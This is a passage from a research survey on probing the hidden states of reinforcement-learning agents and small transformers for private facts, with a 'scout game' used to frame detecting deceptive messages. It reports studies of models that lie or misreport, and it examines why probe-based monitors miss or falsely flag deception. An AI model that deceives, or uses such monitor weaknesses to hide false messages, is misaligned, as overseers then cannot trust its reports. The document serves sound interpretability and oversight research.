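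   E_real[F(h, b)] − log E_shuffled[exp F(h, b)]

4. Take the highest value reached as the estimate. In theory, this quantity can never exceed the true mutual information.

To see why this works, suppose the two sites in the scout game are equally likely and the scout's hidden state always identifies the right one. Every real pair then matches, but only half of the shuffled pairs do. Let F give log 2 to a matching pair and a huge negative score to any other. The first term is log 2 and the second is log(½ × 2 + ½ × 0) = 0, so the estimate is log 2, or 1 bit. If the hidden state had nothing to do with the site, real and shuffled pairs would have the same distribution, and the highest possible estimate would be 0.

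One test environment was a T-shaped maze in which the agent walks down a corridor and turns up or down at the end to find a treasure worth 4 points. Only its first observation shows which way to turn. A corridor of length 50 has 51 positions, and the treasure can be in two places, which gives 102 states, so the belief can contain at most log₂ 102 = 6.67 bits. The best agents' hidden states contained about 6.5 bits of information about the belief, and no agent with less than 5 bits earned the maximum return. Information and return rose together across training, with a correlation of 0.82. In the other four environments of the main experiments, the correlation was between 0.53 and 0.60.

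The total can still be misleading about whether the agent remembers the one fact it observed privately. A network that tracked its position perfectly but forgot where the treasure was would have log₂ 51 = 5.67 bits, more than the 5-bit minimum, while a network that remembered only the treasure's location would have 1 bit. In the maze, the agent's success shows that it remembers, because an agent that had forgotten would take the wrong turn half the time. In a signalling game, the sender's message may be false, so its behaviour doesn't show what it remembers in the same way, and the experimenter needs a private-information probe for the specific fact.

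In two other environments, the agent climbs a mountain and observes only a noisy reading of its altitude. Its position is continuous, so Lambrechts and colleagues approximated the belief with a large set of guesses about the state, which they updated after every observation. In the harder version, the agent also has to work out which way it is facing, and returns increased sharply as the information in the hidden state rose from 2.5 to 4.5 bits.

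### Facts an agent discards

Training on reward encourages an agent to track what affects its reward, but the agent also observes things that don't. Lambrechts and colleagues added variables that drifted at random and had no effect on the task, and gave the agent a noisy reading of each one at every step. As a GRU agent trained, its hidden state came to carry more information about the relevant variables and less about the irrelevant ones. This continued long after the agent had found the best policy, so a probe's result can depend on when the experimenter saved the network, even if the agent's behaviour has stopped changing.

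With four irrelevant variables, the hidden state still carried more information about them than about the relevant ones, because the irrelevant variables, which drifted, contained much more information. A successful probe therefore doesn't show that the decoded fact matters to the agent.

A failed probe is just as hard to interpret, because the agent may have seen the fact and discarded it. Suppose a scout sees the resource and a trap beside it, but the scout's reward has never depended on the trap. If a probe for the trap does no better than chance, the scout probably isn't concealing the trap when it fails to signal it.

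The same applies to some false messages. A rival scout that swaps X and Y has to retain the site because the site determines which symbol it sends. A rival that sends Y in every episode doesn't need the site, and training may remove that information. Both scouts mislead the receiver when the resource is at A, but a probe may find the site only in the scout that swaps the symbols.

A linear probe can also miss a fact that the network retains. Suppose two units in the scout's network are each either positive or negative, and they have the same sign when the resource is at A and opposite signs when it is at B. Together they carry 1 bit about the site, but in the form of an exclusive-or, which a linear probe can't compute. An experimenter whose probe fails has several possibilities to check:

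| Possible reason for a failed linear probe | Check |
|---|---|
| The agent never registered the fact | Probe the hidden state immediately after the observation |
| It registered the fact and later lost it | Compare probes at successive steps of the episode |
| Training removed the fact | Compare saved copies of the network from different stages of training |
| The network stores it in a non-linear form | Try a small non-linear classifier, or estimate mutual information |
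| The fact is in another layer or at another position | Probe the other layers and positions |

Results from Q-learning may not carry over to agents trained by other methods. Lambrechts and colleagues note that estimating the return of every action generally requires more information than choosing the best one. They expected similar results for policy-gradient methods but did not test those methods. Allchin's GRU failed to track a state when trained with A2C, which suggests that the choice of algorithm matters.

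When Lambrechts and colleagues made the agents take more random actions, the hidden state carried less information about the belief, although this information increased over training even when every action was random. A probe fitted to ordinary play might therefore do worse in the unusual episodes where an experimenter suspects deception.

### Another agent's destination

Representing what a receiver is about to do could help a sender mislead it. Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018), in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, looked for such representations in a cooperative game. Three agents move around a plane with three landmarks, and they get the highest reward when each landmark has an agent near it and no agents collide. They send no messages. Each agent sees its own position and velocity and the relative positions of the landmarks and the other agents. Its network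 has two hidden layers and no memory.

Matiisen and colleagues trained the agents for 100,000 episodes with MADDPG, the method Lowe and colleagues had developed for the speaker and listener. They then recorded 4,000 more episodes and used three quarters of them to train linear decoders to predict, from one agent's activations, which landmark another agent would be covering at the end of the episode. They trained a separate decoder for each of the 25 steps.

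On the remaining episodes, a decoder on the first hidden layer predicted the other agents' final landmarks with 50% to 70% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. It beat chance from the first step and improved as each episode went on. Decoders on the raw observations and the second hidden layer did worse, and a decoder on the network's output did no better than chance. The hidden layers get all their information from the observations, so the first layer must have put some of it into a form that a linear decoder can use. The second layer is closer to the choice of action and may have lost some of this information.

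Chance may be too low a baseline. The agents try to cover different landmarks, so an agent's own destination rules out one option for each of the others. If they always succeeded, a decoder that recovered only the agent's own destination could guess between the remaining two landmarks and be right 50% of the time. The lower end of the reported range therefore doesn't require any representation of the other agents. The upper end does seem to require more, though this could be as simple as which landmark each agent is closest to. The labels also record where each agent ended up, which may differ from where it was first heading.

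The baseline problem was even more serious for the first set of agents because they had developed favourite landmarks. In the run that Matiisen and colleagues describe, one agent went to the same landmark in 99% of the episodes in which the group covered all three. A decoder could predict this agent's landmark almost perfectly by always giving the same answer, without using the activations. The researchers therefore shuffled the agents' order in every training episode, which prevented them from relying on fixed roles, and used the agents trained this way for the results above.

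To test agents with unfamiliar partners, two of the three were replaced with simple programs, called "Sheldons", that always went straight to a fixed landmark. The remaining agent had to go to the landmark left over. The agent with the 99% preference completed the task in 78% of episodes when its favourite landmark was free, but in only 5% and 2% when it had to go to one of the other two. Shuffling the order of the agents during training removed most of this gap.

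This test measured whether the group covered the landmarks and did not check whether the decoder still worked. An agent that failed with the Sheldons might not have represented where they were going, or it might have done so and gone to its favourite landmark anyway. Applying the original decoder to the Sheldon episodes would help distinguish these explanations. The same question arises when a scout meets an unfamiliar receiver, since a probe for the receiver's likely destination may work only for partners seen in training.

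### Belief geometry in transformers

Recent work has tested whether transformers represent the whole probability distribution or only the most likely answer. The transformers in these experiments learn to predict the next symbol in a sequence. They receive no reward, choose no actions and have no private observation to hide.

Consider a source with three hidden states, 0, 1 and 2. At each step, it stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to either of the others with probability 0.05 each. It then emits the symbol for its new state with probability 0.85, or either of the other symbols with probability 0.075 each. An observer who sees only the symbols starts with a probability of 1/3 for each state and updates by Bayes' rule:

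| Symbols so far | State 0 | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| 0, 0 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0, 1 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.05 |

Since the three probabilities add up to 1, each row is a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. Longer sequences give more points, and for some sources these form a fractal. According to *Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026), Shai and colleagues (2024) were the first to show that this pattern can be recovered from a small transformer trained only to predict the next symbol. A linear map from its residual stream activations gives approximately the right point in the triangle for each sequence.

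Training a network to predict the next symbol encourages it to represent the belief, because the belief contains everything in the past that helps to predict the future. Training by reward encourages this less strongly. Lambrechts and colleagues' reward-trained agents gradually lost information about drifting variables that a predictor would have to track if the next symbol included readings of them.

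Ehrlich and colleagues extended the work on belief geometry to sequences produced by two interacting agents. Each agent is a small random automaton with its own hidden memory, and one agent's output symbol is the other's next input. A four-layer transformer receives all the symbols and predicts the next pair. The transformer observes the exchange from outside, so its "beliefs" are probabilities about what each agent's memory contains.

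A combined belief needs a probability for every combination of hidden states. In the main experiment, the first agent has three states and the second has two. The observer must also track the second agent's latest symbol, which can take two values. This gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations, and because their probabilities sum to 1, the belief has 11 independent numbers. If the beliefs about the two agents are separate, 2 numbers are enough for the first agent and 3 for the second, a total of 5.

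Ehrlich and colleagues prove that an observer can keep a separate belief about each agent's memory without losing information, if the beliefs start out independent and the observer sees every symbol the agents send. Given those symbols, evidence about one agent's memory provides no further information about another's. Separate beliefs also need fewer numbers than a combined belief, and the difference grows quickly with more agents. For five three-state agents that pass symbols around a ring, the combined belief would need 59,048 numbers and the separate beliefs only 40.

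The transformer learned the more compact representation, which keeps its beliefs about each agent separate. After 50,000 training steps, linear probes on its final layer recovered the beliefs about each agent from separate subspaces, with an R² of at least 0.992. R² is the share of the variation in the true beliefs that the probe accounts for, and 1 is perfect. When the researchers paired the activations with beliefs from other sequences, R² stayed near 0. In rings of three to five agents, the number of dimensions the activations mainly used differed by at most one from the number expected for separate beliefs.

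Some of this score doesn't depend on training. When Ehrlich and colleagues swapped the two agents' roles, the probes reached an R² of at least 0.83 on a transformer with random weights, and at least 0.998 after training. The belief depends largely on the last few symbols, and even an untrained transformer passes these along in a form that a linear probe can partly use. An untrained GRU might similarly carry traces of its first input for several steps, so a probe for a remembered fact also needs to be compared with one on an untrained network.

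### Changing the belief about one agent

A probe can recover a belief that has no effect on the network's output. To test for an effect, Ehrlich and colleagues replaced the belief about one agent with a belief from another sequence and left the other agent's alone. They first fitted a linear map from the beliefs to the final-layer activations:

h ≈ c + E₁b₁ + E₂b₂

Here b₁ and b₂ are the beliefs about the two agents, and the matrices E₁ and E₂ describe how the activations change with each belief. To change the first belief from b₁ to b₁′, the researchers added E₁(b₁′ − b₁) to the activations. They then compared the transformer's next prediction with the one that Bayes' rule gives for b₁′ and b₂.

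The distance between the two predictions was measured by KL divergence, which is zero when they are the same. The edit removed about 98% of the distance found with unedited activations. This average excludes the 22% to 30% of cases in which the edit should have had too small an effect on the prediction to measure. Partial edits, such as moving the belief halfway, gave predictions close to the correct intermediate ones. The transformer therefore seems to have learned how its predictions should vary with the belief, rather than just memorising particular sequences.

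The edits were made at the last layer, which is followed only by a normalisation step and the output weights. They show that the output depends on the beliefs represented there, but give less evidence about how the earlier layers compute those beliefs. They also change only one prediction, whereas a reward-trained agent with a changed belief might act differently for many steps.

Edits along the directions that the probes read worked poorly. Ehrlich and colleagues found that a probe sometimes picks out directions in which the activations vary only slightly. These directions reflect the belief but have little effect on the prediction. The directions for reading a belief and those for writing it had an average overlap of only 0.05. If editing a scout's hidden state along its probe direction doesn't change the symbol, the scout may still use the site, and the experimenter may have edited the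 wrong direction.

The edits worked less well in two pairs of agents. Both pairs included a simple two-state source called "sns", in which one symbol appears only when the source returns from its second state to its first. In one pair, the edits removed 74% and 90% of the distance to the target prediction, depending on which agent's belief the researchers changed. In the other, the figures were 69% and −41%, the negative value meaning that the edit moved the prediction further from the target. Limiting the edit to directions that the other agent's belief didn't use changed −41% to +14%, so the original edit had partly damaged that other belief. Ehrlich and colleagues don't know why these two pairs behaved differently.

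### When the observer misses part of the exchange

An observer's beliefs about two agents separate neatly only if the observer sees every symbol. Removing one agent's symbols, which Ehrlich and colleagues call "coarse-graining", links the two beliefs. Similarly, when you hear only one side of a telephone call, what you conclude about the caller you can't hear depends on what you think the other person knows. This link can make the sequence harder to represent, even though there are fewer symbols to predict.

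The experiment used five pairs of agents, and each agent had five hidden states and three symbols. An ideal observer of both agents needs about 8 dimensions to represent most of the variation in its beliefs, while an ideal observer of only one needs about 22. For each pair, one transformer was trained on all the symbols and two were trained on a single agent's symbols.

| Symbols the transformer sees | Average number of dimensions for 95% of the variation | Range |
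|---|---|---|
| Both agents' | 16 | 10 to 21 |
| Only the second agent's | 28 | 12 to 42 |
| Only the first agent's | 27 | 23 to 34 |

In all ten comparisons within the same pair of agents, the transformer that saw fewer symbols used more dimensions, though in one case by only two. The difference was not consistent at a lower threshold of 80% of the variation. The activations contain things besides beliefs, which would explain why even the transformers that saw everything used about twice as many dimensions as an ideal observer would need.

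Agents with private observations usually miss some of what happens. In the scout game, the receiver hears the scout's symbol but doesn't see what the scout saw. If the scout may be an ally or a rival, hearing X makes both "ally and A" and "rival and B" more likely. This links the receiver's beliefs about the scout's loyalty and the site, so the receiver may not keep them in separate subspaces.

A linear probe could still recover the probability of A from a linear representation of the combined belief, because that probability is the sum of the probabilities of "ally and A" and "rival and A". Changing the belief about the site would be harder, because the experimenter would also have to decide what should happen to the belief about the scout's loyalty.

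Ehrlich and colleagues' results come from small transformers and artificial sequences with known rules, and they don't yet show whether pretrained language models separate agents in the same way. Their survey of earlier work includes some related evidence. Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that linear probes on a language model could recover both what a character in a story believes and what an all-knowing observer would believe. A deceptive sender would benefit from similarly distinguishing the true site from the receiver's belief about it. Pereira and Zuidema (2026) found that a model can represent a situation accurately and then fail to maintain that representation as it reasons, so researchers should probe the agent as it composes its message.

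### Private facts and messages in the same experiment

A brief search for studies from 2025 and 2026 found none that decodes a private fact from a sender in a multi-agent environment and compares it with a message the sender had an incentive to falsify. Jayabahu's experiment comes close. It decoded a secret bit from a model that lied to rivals, but the model was answering a user, not another agent learning in the same environment.

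Two other recent papers cover part of the comparison, probing for deception but not for the agent's private information. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) studies language-model agents that may misreport how a task went. It tests whether hidden states from before the first step that reveals an agent's honesty can predict whether the agent will be honest. *AgentDecept* similarly trains probes to predict falsification, concealment and equivocation.

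*Decoding Communications with Partial Information* (2025) recovers hidden facts about a game from the agents' messages and actions. A decoder that relies on this evidence can't independently check whether the messages are true, because it could learn a reversed code as easily as an honest one.

The card game Coup would suit the full comparison. In *Strategy Masking* (2025), recurrent Q-learning agents play Coup and can claim cards they don't hold, at the risk of a challenge from another player. The claims have fixed meanings, so the experimenter doesn't have to decipher them. But each agent's input includes its own cards, so a probe that recovered them might only find a copy of the input. Showing the cards once and then hiding them, as Wu and Xiao did with their agents' states, would make the probe a test of memory.

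Wu and Xiao's environment would need only a change of incentives to test for deception. Their agents share a reward, and every mismatch between the intended and transmitted tokens came from noise that the researchers added. If some senders were instead rewarded when their partner got their state wrong, they would still need to remember that state to choose their own actions, so training would favor preserving accurate information about it even if the messages became false. Most senders would have to remain cooperative, or the receivers would learn to ignore the messages. The experimenter could then probe the sender for its own state and the receiver for its estimate of that state, at the same step of the same episode.

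## Whether the policy uses what a probe can read

A probe may decode the correct site from a rival scout's hidden state even if the scout's messages don't depend on the site. The scout received the site as an input, and a network can carry an input forward without using it. For example, a scout that sends Y in every episode could still have a trace of the site in its hidden state.

### Copies of the input

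A hidden state can't contain more information about the site than the observations it came from, but it can easily contain as much. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if a representation preserves its input completely, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. If the agent can see a fact, we should therefore expect high probe accuracy even when the network doesn't use that fact.

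The experimenter can fit the same probe to the raw observation and to an untrained copy of the network. What these baselines show depends on where the fact comes from:

- If the scout can still see the site when it sends its symbol, a probe on the raw observation will succeed too. Decoding the site from the hidden state then shows almost nothing.
- If the site was visible earlier and is now hidden, a probe on the current observation should do no better than chance, so the untrained copy is the more useful baseline.
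- If the scout had to work out the site from several clues, a linear probe may fail on the raw clues and succeed on the hidden state. Provided the untrained copy does worse, some of the work happened inside the trained network.

A scout could pass both comparisons and still send symbols that don't depend on the site. It might remember the site only because it has to walk there later.

### Random labels as a control

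A probe is a trained model, so it may have learned the task instead of finding the answer in the activations. Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks to measure this. They trained probes to predict which of 45 parts of speech each word was, using the vectors that the language model ELMo produces for the words in a sentence. For the control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control.

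| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probe gained only 0.1 points on the real task, but it was far better at memorising. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

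Later work questioned how to interpret the control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that its probing method reached 74.48% on random tags, which suggested the method was unselective, although another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that a representation can't help with random tags. A representation that clearly identifies each word does help, because the probe can then look up the word's tag.

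The control also has to account for the shortcuts in the data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies hidden states along a chain of reasoning, where early and late positions succeed at different rates. One of its controls gives each position a fixed random label, which a probe can learn only by recognising the position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

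For the scout, random labels for the two sites would be useless as a control because they can only match the original labelling, reverse it, or give both sites the same label, and a probe that reads the site could learn any of these. The experimenter should instead assign a random label to each complete starting layout, where layouts can also differ in details unrelated to the resource. Successive steps need a control for position, as in the reasoning study.

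*Understanding AI from the Inside* treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation really encodes the property. But a probe could also be highly selective on a copy of the site that the policy doesn't use, because control tasks test only the probe.

### Removing the decoded fact

To find out whether a network uses a property, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed it and measured the damage. Their procedure has five steps:

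1. Train a linear probe for the property.
2. Remove from every activation the directions that this probe reads.
3. Train another probe on what remains, and repeat until no linear probe clearly beats naming the most common value.
4. Run the rest of the network on the edited activations and measure its performance.
5. Repeat the test after removing the same number of random directions.

They applied this to BERT, a language model that predicts words. A probe detected the start of a phrase with 85.12% accuracy, compared with 59.25% for always giving the more common answer. Yet removing this information barely changed BERT's word accuracy, which went from 94.00% to 94.21%. Across six properties, probe accuracy had no significant correlation with how much removing the property harmed BERT's predictions.

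The removal method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), has since proved rather imprecise. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the tests in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. They compared INLP with mean projection, which removes only one direction per class, based on the difference between that class's average activation and the average of the others. BERT's word accuracy without removal was 94.12%.

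| Property removed | INLP | As many random directions | Mean projection | As many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.74% | 4.67% | 79.49% | 93.98% |
| Detailed part of speech | 14.6% | 4.86% | 65.39% | 93.85% |
| Broad part of speech | 72.95% | 90.21% | 86.87% | 94.05% |

INLP needed up to 779 projections, and in two of the three cases random projections did more damage than targeted ones. This contradicts the original study, where removing each of these properties did more damage than the random control. With mean projection, targeted removal did more damage in all three cases. LEACE, a related method that provably removes all linear information about a property, gave similar results. The mean projection and LEACE results therefore support the original conclusion that BERT uses these three properties, and they are better evidence for it than the original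 study's results.

With only two sites, the experimenter needs to remove one direction. Let μ_A and μ_B be the scout's average hidden states for each site, m the point halfway between them, and u the unit vector from μ_B towards μ_A. The edited state is

h′ = h − [u · (h − m)] u

The averages for A and B are now the same. If a rival had been switching between X and Y according to the site, its symbol should now depend much less on the site. A rival that always sends Y should keep sending it.

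If removing a fact has no effect, the network may have restored it. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about broad parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 5.72 to 12.69 points, because non-linear traces had survived. A recurrent scout could recover the site from similar traces or from an observation that still shows it, so the experimenter should repeat the removal at every step up to the message.

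### When a representation counts as a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for calling an internal representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means that the decoded representation is mostly right on questions the network should be able to answer. For the scout, these are questions about episodes in which it had a clear view of the site. Accuracy alone is weak evidence because the probe may be detecting another property that coincides with the truth in the data. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested published probes for true and false sentences on a set of common facts. The probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the set included negated sentences.

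Coherence requires the decoded probabilities to be logically consistent. A standard two-way probe gives P(A) + P(B) = 1 by construction, so checking that sum tells us nothing about the scout. With a third site, the experimenter could fit separate yes-or-no probes for "at A", "at B" and "at A or B", then check whether the first two probabilities add up to the third.

If a representation is uniform, one frozen probe should decode it for allies and rivals, at early and late steps, and in unfamiliar layouts. Jayabahu shows why the probe has to stay frozen. He gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 variants of the instruction to deceive rivals. Probes fitted separately to each variant's ally trials had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, which alone would suggest that the model no longer represented the truth under some instructions. A single probe fitted on a reference instruction scored between 0.875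 and 1.000 on the same trials.

Use is harder to test because the effect of a belief depends on the agent's goals. As Herrmann and Levinstein note, a system that aims to deceive also does better with true beliefs, so an experimenter can't expect truer beliefs to produce truer statements. In the scout game, though, we can predict the effect of an edit exactly. Suppose the resource is at A and the experimenter changes either the site in the scout's hidden state or the symbol it is about to send:

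| Scout | Normal symbol | Site changed to B | Planned symbol changed to Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | X | Y | Y |
| Rival | Y | X | Y |

Changing the site should therefore push allies and rivals in opposite directions. If the same edit makes both favour Y, the experimenter has probably mistaken the outgoing symbol for the site, which testing only allies would not reveal.

Herrmann and Levinstein were considering a general representation of truth in a language model, one that would work for sentences on any subject. The scout's representation covers only one fact, so the coherence and uniformity tests constrain it less. If the representation passes all four tests, the scout has a belief about the site in a modest sense. An agent whose representation of the site could be decoded but was never used would fail the last test, use.

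### Steering a Sokoban agent

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot policies, distinguishes three results that people often confuse. A feature is weakly decodable if a probe works on new data like its training data, and strongly decodable if the same probe still works when the experimenter deliberately changes the input. It is steerable if shifting the activations along the probe's direction has the same effect as a real change in the feature would.

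The best demonstration of steering in a reinforcement-learning agent is in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Bush, Chung and colleagues studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. A badly placed box can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning ahead helps. The agent has three recurrent layers, and each keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board.

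For each square, the probes predicted two things from those numbers:

- whether the agent would step onto the square later, and from which direction;
- whether a box would later leave the square, and in which direction.

The probes far outperformed probes fitted to the raw board. Their predictions also improved when Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, which gave the network time to compute while the board stayed the same. The predictions wouldn't have improved in this way if the probes were reading only a static copy of the input.

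To test whether the agent acted on these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's "never" vector to squares on the short route at every step. At the start of the long route, they added the vector for the correct direction. They counted an edit as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They used 200 levels for rerouting the agent and 200 for rerouting a box.

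| Layer edited | Agent rerouted, probe vectors | Agent rerouted, random vectors | Box rerouted, probe vectors | Box rerouted, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors were about as large as the probe vectors and sometimes worked well. Their success rates had a standard deviation of up to 38 points between sets, so a single random control could have been misleading. The probe vectors still did much better on average. A success also required the agent to complete a whole alternative route, so the edits did more than disrupt its next move.

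This is strong evidence that the agent uses the plans the probes decode. But the agent plays alone and sees the whole board. Its plan is also closer to its actions than a private fact is to a message, which may have made it easier to steer.

### A partner's goal that was readable but hard to edit

Cao's blog post *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* (2026), which has not been peer reviewed, describes a small attempt to extend this method to two agents. The agents start at the bottom of a 9 × 7 grid and must reach goals at the top through three corridors, with a penalty if they collide. Each agent knows its own goal but must infer its partner's by watching the partner move.

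A linear probe on one agent's recurrent state predicted the partner's corridor with a macro F1 of 0.344 at the start, about chance, and 0.903 by step five. (Macro F1 is the average across classes of a score that combines the share of a class's cases the probe finds with the share of its predictions of that class that are right.) Cao then added the probe's vector for a corridor to the agent's state during an episode. The agent's action probabilities shifted slightly at that step, but its longer-term behaviour didn't change. Only the vector for the right-hand corridor had a larger immediate effect than a random vector, 1.35 times as large.

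Cao favors a geometric explanation. A probe finds the direction that best predicts the partner's goal, but the policy may respond to a different direction. Suppose one unit in a network always equals +1 for the left corridor and −1 for the right, and another carries the same signal with noise. The probe puts nearly all its weight on the clean unit. If the policy uses only the noisy one, editing along the probe's direction barely changes its behavior, even though the policy does use information about the goal. In Ehrlich and colleagues' transformers, the directions for reading a belief also differed from those for changing it.

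*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence for this explanation in a language model. The study tested Gemma-2-9B-Instruct as it judged factual statements under an instruction to answer incorrectly. It used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into thousands of separate features, to compare the features that a truth probe weights most heavily with those that most affect the model's answer. Only about 12% of the top features were the same.

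Removing features that were on both lists changed up to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number of features that were only on the probe's list changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The contrast was weaker when the researchers chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, with changes of 12.2%, 8.5% and 1.0% respectively. Features that were only on the probe's list therefore had some influence on the answers.

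A layer can also be easy to decode but have little causal importance. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) finds that in *Chameleon-7B*, a model that handles text and images, a full probe's accuracy is saturated at every layer, while interventions have their largest effect at layer 5. Probe accuracy alone would therefore give an experimenter no reason to choose layer 5 for editing.

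Cao's result has simpler possible explanations too. The partner's position may reveal its corridor by step five, and Cao reports no probe on the raw observation, so the rise in F1 could partly reflect a copy of what the agent sees. The effect of a brief edit might also fade as the agent continues to watch its real partner, whereas Bush and colleagues repeated part of their edit at every step.

The two agents also shared weights, which Cao identifies as a serious confound. A network that plays both roles needs features for its own route to the left, centre and right corridors. If these features also respond to another agent in the same position, a probe can decode the partner's goal even if the network has not learned to infer the partner's intentions. Training separate networks would remove this explanation. In the scout game, shared weights could also make the sender's and receiver's representations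 similar for reasons unrelated to communication.

*Representation Without Control* (2026) argues that decoding and steering together are a stronger test than either alone. Successful steering shows that an edit along the probe's direction can affect the policy, but a failure like Cao's is inconclusive.

### Tasks that don't need memory

An agent may have little use for hidden knowledge if the game doesn't reward using it. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) trained agents with and without recurrent memory in 37 cooperative scenarios. Each agent had its own weights, and they repeated every training run with ten random seeds. Memory significantly improved returns in 16 scenarios. In the other 21, agents that responded only to their current observation did about as well.

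They also measured whether agents depended on the past at all:

I(H; A | O)

The information that an agent's memory H carries about its action A, beyond what the current observation O provides, exceeded a baseline from shuffled actions in all 37 scenarios. Many agents therefore had memories that were related to their actions but gave them no measurable advantage, just as Lambrechts and colleagues' agents carried information about irrelevant variables.

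A separate measure was whether one agent's private history and observation helped predict a teammate's action beyond what the teammate's own history and observation predicted.

| Benchmark | Memory improved returns | Private information predicted a teammate's actions |
|---|---|---|
| MPE (speaker and listener, landmarks) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| SMAX V1 (combat) | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SMAX V2 (combat) | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
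| MaBrax (simulated robots) | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Hanabi (card game) | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Overcooked V1 (shared kitchen) | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Overcooked V2 (shared kitchen) | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

The headline figure depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks, since 16 of the 21 scenarios without a benefit are kitchen layouts. A non-significant difference over ten seeds also doesn't show that two kinds of agent are equally good. In Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own, so the lack of a benefit probably reflects the training algorithms, which Tessera and colleagues say did not use memory well there.

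An agent can also use private information without remembering it, as a scout does if it signals while the site is still visible. A benchmark result on memory therefore can't show whether private knowledge matters. Before fitting probes for a remembered fact, though, an experimenter should train a memoryless version of the agent. If that version gets as much reward, training puts little pressure on the original agent to keep the fact.

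### How many flagged mismatches are real

Even an accurate probe can produce mostly false alarms when false messages are rare. Suppose 2% of 10,000 messages give the receiver a false reading, and a probe decodes the site correctly 90% of the time. The experimenter flags every message where the decoded site differs from the receiver's reading.

- Of the 200 false messages, the probe decodes the site correctly for 180, and these become true alarms.
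- Of the 9,800 true messages, the probe gets the site wrong for 980, and these become false alarms.

Only 180 of the 1,160 flagged messages are genuine mismatches, or 15.5%. In general, for probe accuracy a and a share f of false messages, the genuine share is

af / [af + (1 − a)(1 − f)]

| Probe accuracy | False messages | Genuine share of flagged messages |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 15.5% |
| 99% | 2% | 66.9% |
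| 90% | 20% | 69.2% |

This calculation assumes that there are only two sites, that the experimenter knows the receiver's reading without error, that the scout represents the correct site in every episode, and that the probe is equally accurate on true and false messages. The last assumption can fail badly. Jayabahu's probe trained only on ally trials ranked rival trials almost perfectly backwards, so a similar probe on the scout might miss nearly every false message, and the mismatches it did flag might all be probe errors. Even a genuine mismatch could have an innocent cause, such as random exploration.

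In a simulator, the experimenter can remove the 980 false alarms by checking the true site, because the receiver was right in each of them. The problem is serious when nobody knows the truth and the probe has to be used in its place, as in monitoring a deployed system.

It is easier to estimate what share of messages are false than to identify which ones are. If a is the probe's accuracy and f is the share of messages that are false, the probe flags a share af + (1 − a)(1 − f). In this example a is 90% and the flagged share is 11.6%, so f = (0.116 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 2%. But the estimate is very sensitive to the assumed accuracy. With the same flagged share, assuming 91% accuracy gives 3.2%, and assuming 89% gives 0.8%.

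### When a linear probe finds nothing

A linear probe that scores at chance may have missed a fact that the network encodes in another form, in another layer or at another step. The test set may also be too small to detect a fact that is only weakly encoded. With 300 test episodes and two equally likely sites, sampling error is about ±6 percentage points at 95% confidence, so an observed accuracy of 50% is compatible with a true accuracy of 55%.

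The obvious next step is a non-linear probe, but Hewitt and Liang's results show the danger of giving a probe too much capacity. The danger depends on which fact is being probed. In Allchin's odd-or-even task, a flexible probe could do the calculation itself if the hidden state kept a list of the symbols. But no probe can work out a site that is no longer visible from a state that has lost it. If a flexible probe predicts such a site on unseen episodes, the state must still contain the information, though perhaps in a form that the policy can't use.

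A non-linear probe can also mislead in the scout game by decoding the site after the network has stopped representing it separately. A network that acts as an ally in some episodes and a rival in others could compute its symbol early and then discard the site. If its hidden state then encodes only that it is a rival and that it will send Y, a non-linear probe can still recover that the resource is at A, because a rival sends Y only when it has seen the resource there.

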